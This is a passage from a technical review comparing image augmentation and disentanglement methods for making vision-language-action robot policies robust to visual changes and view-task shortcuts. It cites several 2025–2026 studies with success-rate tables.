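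Their rule matches SVEA's, which also leaves the actor's images unaltered. It contradicts the rule from SADA, whose small networks did better when the actor trained on altered images too. But the methods differ in more than network size. SADA builds on SAC, whose actor update does not use this ratio. SADA's actor also trains equally on ordinary and altered images, whereas the actors in the failed VLA runs trained only on altered ones. Training the actor only on altered images hurt SADA too. Grooten and Vanschoren did not try an equal mixture for the actor, so their results do not rule out SADA's approach for VLA models.

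SVEA's explanation of how the actor benefits cannot apply to these models. Grooten and Vanschoren froze the vision-language part of each model, so the critic's errors could not change the visual features that the actor receives. They argue that the benefit comes through the critic's feedback:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the critic's estimate of future reward from state s, and a positive δ means a step went better than expected. PPO combines the δ values over several steps to decide which actions to make more likely. A critic that ignores irrelevant details should give more accurate feedback, which could explain why π0.5 also improved on the training tasks. It is less clear how better feedback would prepare an actor for sensor noise that was never in its own training images.

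### Separate losses for the actor

Altered images can influence a PPO actor without causing a collapse if they enter through a separate loss. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) showed this in simulation in *What to Ignore, What to React*. Their reinforcement learning method, PAIR-VLA, adds two losses to PPO, each comparing the model's action probabilities for a pair of images. The first loss pulls the probabilities together when the images differ in background and irrelevant objects. The second pushes them apart, up to a limit, when the target object has moved. Ordinary invariance training has no equivalent of the second loss to signal changes that should affect the robot's behaviour.

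The task was to put an object on a plate, and the tests introduced new textures, lighting, object poses and clutter. Over three runs, average success rose from 46.3% to 62.9% for π0.5 and from 77.9% to 87.0% for OpenVLA, another VLA model. Most of π0.5's gain came from bringing the probabilities closer together, which by itself raised success to 58.9%. Success under new lighting rose from 28.5% to 51.7%, although the training pairs never varied the lighting.

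Peng and colleagues did not test the altered images as ordinary augmentation, without the extra losses, so it is unclear how much the losses help. But in an experiment with training camera angles of up to 20 degrees, PAIR-VLA and plain PPO both succeeded about 70% of the time within that range. At 28 degrees, PAIR-VLA succeeded 32.9% of the time and PPO 20.6%, so the losses seem to help the model extrapolate.

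Another option is to finish the reinforcement learning before using altered images. Sun, Su and colleagues (2026) did this for two physical humanoid robots in *Now You See That*. They first trained a teacher policy by reinforcement learning, using exact terrain heights from a simulator. They then trained a student policy to imitate the teacher from depth images altered with random convolution, noise and other simulated camera faults.

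### Altered demonstrations on physical robots

Imitation avoids PPO's difficulty with altered images and has produced clear gains on physical robots. In *Augmentron*, Tandon, Doriwala and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 by imitation on 1,793 demonstrations of three tasks: placing a cup on a saucer, folding a towel and putting a flower in a vase. Their augmentation method keeps the original pixels of the robot and the task objects. It generates a new room or table surface around them and renders it from each camera's position, so the scene stays consistent across cameras and over time.

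For the main comparison, they replaced the images in half of the demonstrations with altered ones, so both training sets contained the same movements and the same amount of data. Each success rate below comes from 150 attempts.

| Test condition | Real images only | Half altered |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Irrelevant objects added | 18.0% | 45.3% |
| Steel work surface instead of wood | 50.7% | 67.3% |

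The gain with added objects is about five times its standard error, and the gain with the steel surface is about three times. In the familiar setting, the gain is 1.9 times its standard error, and success with the cup fell from 86% to 72%. These standard errors include only the variation between attempts, because Tandon and colleagues trained one model per task and recipe.

A much cruder augmentation also did surprisingly well. It left the robot and task objects unchanged but altered the rest of the picture with static, blur, large pixels, black or random colour changes. When irrelevant objects were added, models trained this way succeeded 52.0% of the time, compared with 53.3% for RoboEngine, an earlier method that generates new backgrounds. Augmentron reached 66.0%, but it used three times the original amount of data, while the other two used twice.

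All three methods leave the task objects unaltered, so they cannot remove misleading cues in those objects. In *Task-Relevant and Irrelevant Region-Aware Augmentation for Generalizable Vision-Based Imitation Learning*, Hattori, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) altered the crop and its surroundings separately in the training images. They used imitation to train smaller policies, not VLA models, for a physical robot arm. The arm had to pick artificial tomatoes, pull up artificial carrots and position its gripper around damaged leaves on real lettuces.

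All the tomatoes in the demonstrations were red, while those in the test were orange or yellow. For training, the researchers recoloured the tomatoes orange or yellow-green, pasted extra leaves into the carrot and lettuce pictures, and covered the surroundings with fractal patterns. The table gives success rates in the changed test scenes, from 20 trials each for tomatoes and carrots and 15 for lettuces.

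| Altered in training | Tomatoes | Carrots | Lettuces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop and surroundings | 100% | 95% | 73% |
| Crop only | 80% | 35% | 47% |
| Surroundings only | 0% | 20% | 40% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 40% |

Altering only the surroundings did not improve performance on the tomatoes, whose own colour had changed. The lettuce differences could be due to chance, but the tomato differences are too large for that. The result also depended on knowing in advance what would vary, since one of the two test colours was among the training colours. Hattori and colleagues chose the regions and the alterations by hand.

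### Breaking a link between camera view and task

These robot tests introduced unfamiliar appearances. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instead created a correlation between familiar features. They fine-tuned π0, the predecessor of π0.5, by imitation on a physical arm. In training, one instruction always came with camera view A and the other with view B. When they swapped the views, the robot succeeded only 20% of the time and often carried out the instruction that had gone with the view instead of the one it received.

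Changing the data largely fixed this. When the researchers generated images of each demonstration from the other camera's position, success rose to 55%, and their score for how much the model followed the view fell from 0.6 to 0.15. Adding real demonstrations of a third object from both views gave 75% success and a score of 0. But more variety does not always help. When they increased the number of views in simulation from two to ten but gave each task its own view, another VLA model's success on new pairings of task and view fell to zero, because the view still identified the task.

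The September 2026 paper *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* uses a similar test but adds a representation objective. Its method, DILL, also trains by imitation and works in two stages.

1. Two encoders learn from about 158,000 robot recordings with altered views, backgrounds, lighting and image quality. The task encoder has to give two altered versions of the same clip similar representations. The domain encoder has to do so for different clips with the same alteration. Another loss pushes the outputs of the two encoders towards independence.
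2. The VLA model learns to predict the task encoder's representation of the next few frames. It also forms a representation of the current picture, which a loss pushes towards independence from the domain encoder's output. The model chooses its actions from the prediction and the current representation together.

The researchers split ten LIBERO tasks into two groups and, in training, showed each group only from its own range of camera angles. They then tested the models with the same pairings, with a new angle midway between the two ranges, and with the pairings swapped. The last column shows how often a model carried out a task that was paired with the camera view in training.

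| Model | Familiar pairings | New middle angle | Swapped pairings | Followed the view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 68% | 22% | 0% | 73% |
| Plain imitation with the altered recordings | 82% | 10% | 2% | 69% |
| Future prediction without disentanglement | 76% | 24% | 0% | 65% |
| DILL without future prediction | 50% | 62% | 62% | 3% |
| DILL | 66% | 62% | 58% | 5% |

The key to removing the shortcut is separating the task from the view, which predicting the future does not do by itself. The loss used to separate them encourages independence, a goal that CMID was designed to avoid when factors are correlated. Independence is a reasonable goal in DILL's first stage, because the researchers choose the alterations at random. It is more questionable during fine-tuning, when each view is paired with one group of tasks and removing information about the view could also remove information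 about the task. This may partly explain why DILL without future prediction succeeded only half the time with familiar pairings.

DILL also worked on a physical arm. In training, red targets always appeared with the left camera view and blue targets with the right. When these pairings were swapped, plain imitation succeeded 29.7% of the time and DILL 80.2%. A version that used the current task representation instead of a future one reached 83.3%, so prediction was unnecessary here too. The robot experiments did not include a model trained with augmentation alone.

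### Comparisons on equal data

The simulated DILL experiment comes closest to comparing augmentation and disentanglement on equal data. Plain imitation and DILL used the same altered images, but plain imitation succeeded on 2% of swapped pairings and DILL on 58%. The researchers conclude that augmentation alone does not teach a model which visual factors to ignore.

That conclusion is too broad because, as the paper describes the control, the researchers altered only the recordings used before fine-tuning. They did not change the LIBERO demonstrations, in which the view was linked to the task, so relying on the view still worked throughout fine-tuning. When Xing and colleagues altered the linked demonstrations themselves, most of the shortcut disappeared. Their success rates are not comparable with DILL's, because the robots, tasks and models differ.

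The same control is more informative in tests of unfamiliar appearances, which involved no planted link. On ordinary LIBERO tasks, plain imitation with the altered recordings succeeded 82.0% of the time and DILL 81.6%. When LIBERO-Plus changed the camera, lighting, background and sensor noise, plain imitation succeeded 38.2% of the time and DILL 69.1%. This is good evidence that the representation objective helps beyond the effect of the altered data, although augmentation during fine-tuning might have narrowed the gap. DILL was robust only to visual changes, and succeeded just 2.9% of the time when the instructions changed.

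In *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) also used imitation learning, and they separated the effect of added data from that of an added loss. Their VLA models often repeated a familiar movement after two objects had swapped places. The researchers added demonstrations in which the same instruction required a different movement because the layout had changed. They also added a loss that trains the model on both members of each matching pair in one update. Together, these raised π0.5's success after a swap from 36% to 59% in simulation. Most of the gain came from the data, while the loss added 2 to 5 points on three of the four task sets. But the demonstrations varied the position of objects rather than their appearance, and the loss was not a disentanglement objective.

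None of these studies tests augmentation of the linked demonstrations against a disentanglement objective trained on the same altered images. Researchers could make that comparison in DILL's simulated test by generating the missing camera views for its LIBERO demonstrations, then fine-tuning one model with plain imitation and another with DILL. A reinforcement learning version would also have to keep altered images from destabilising the actor.
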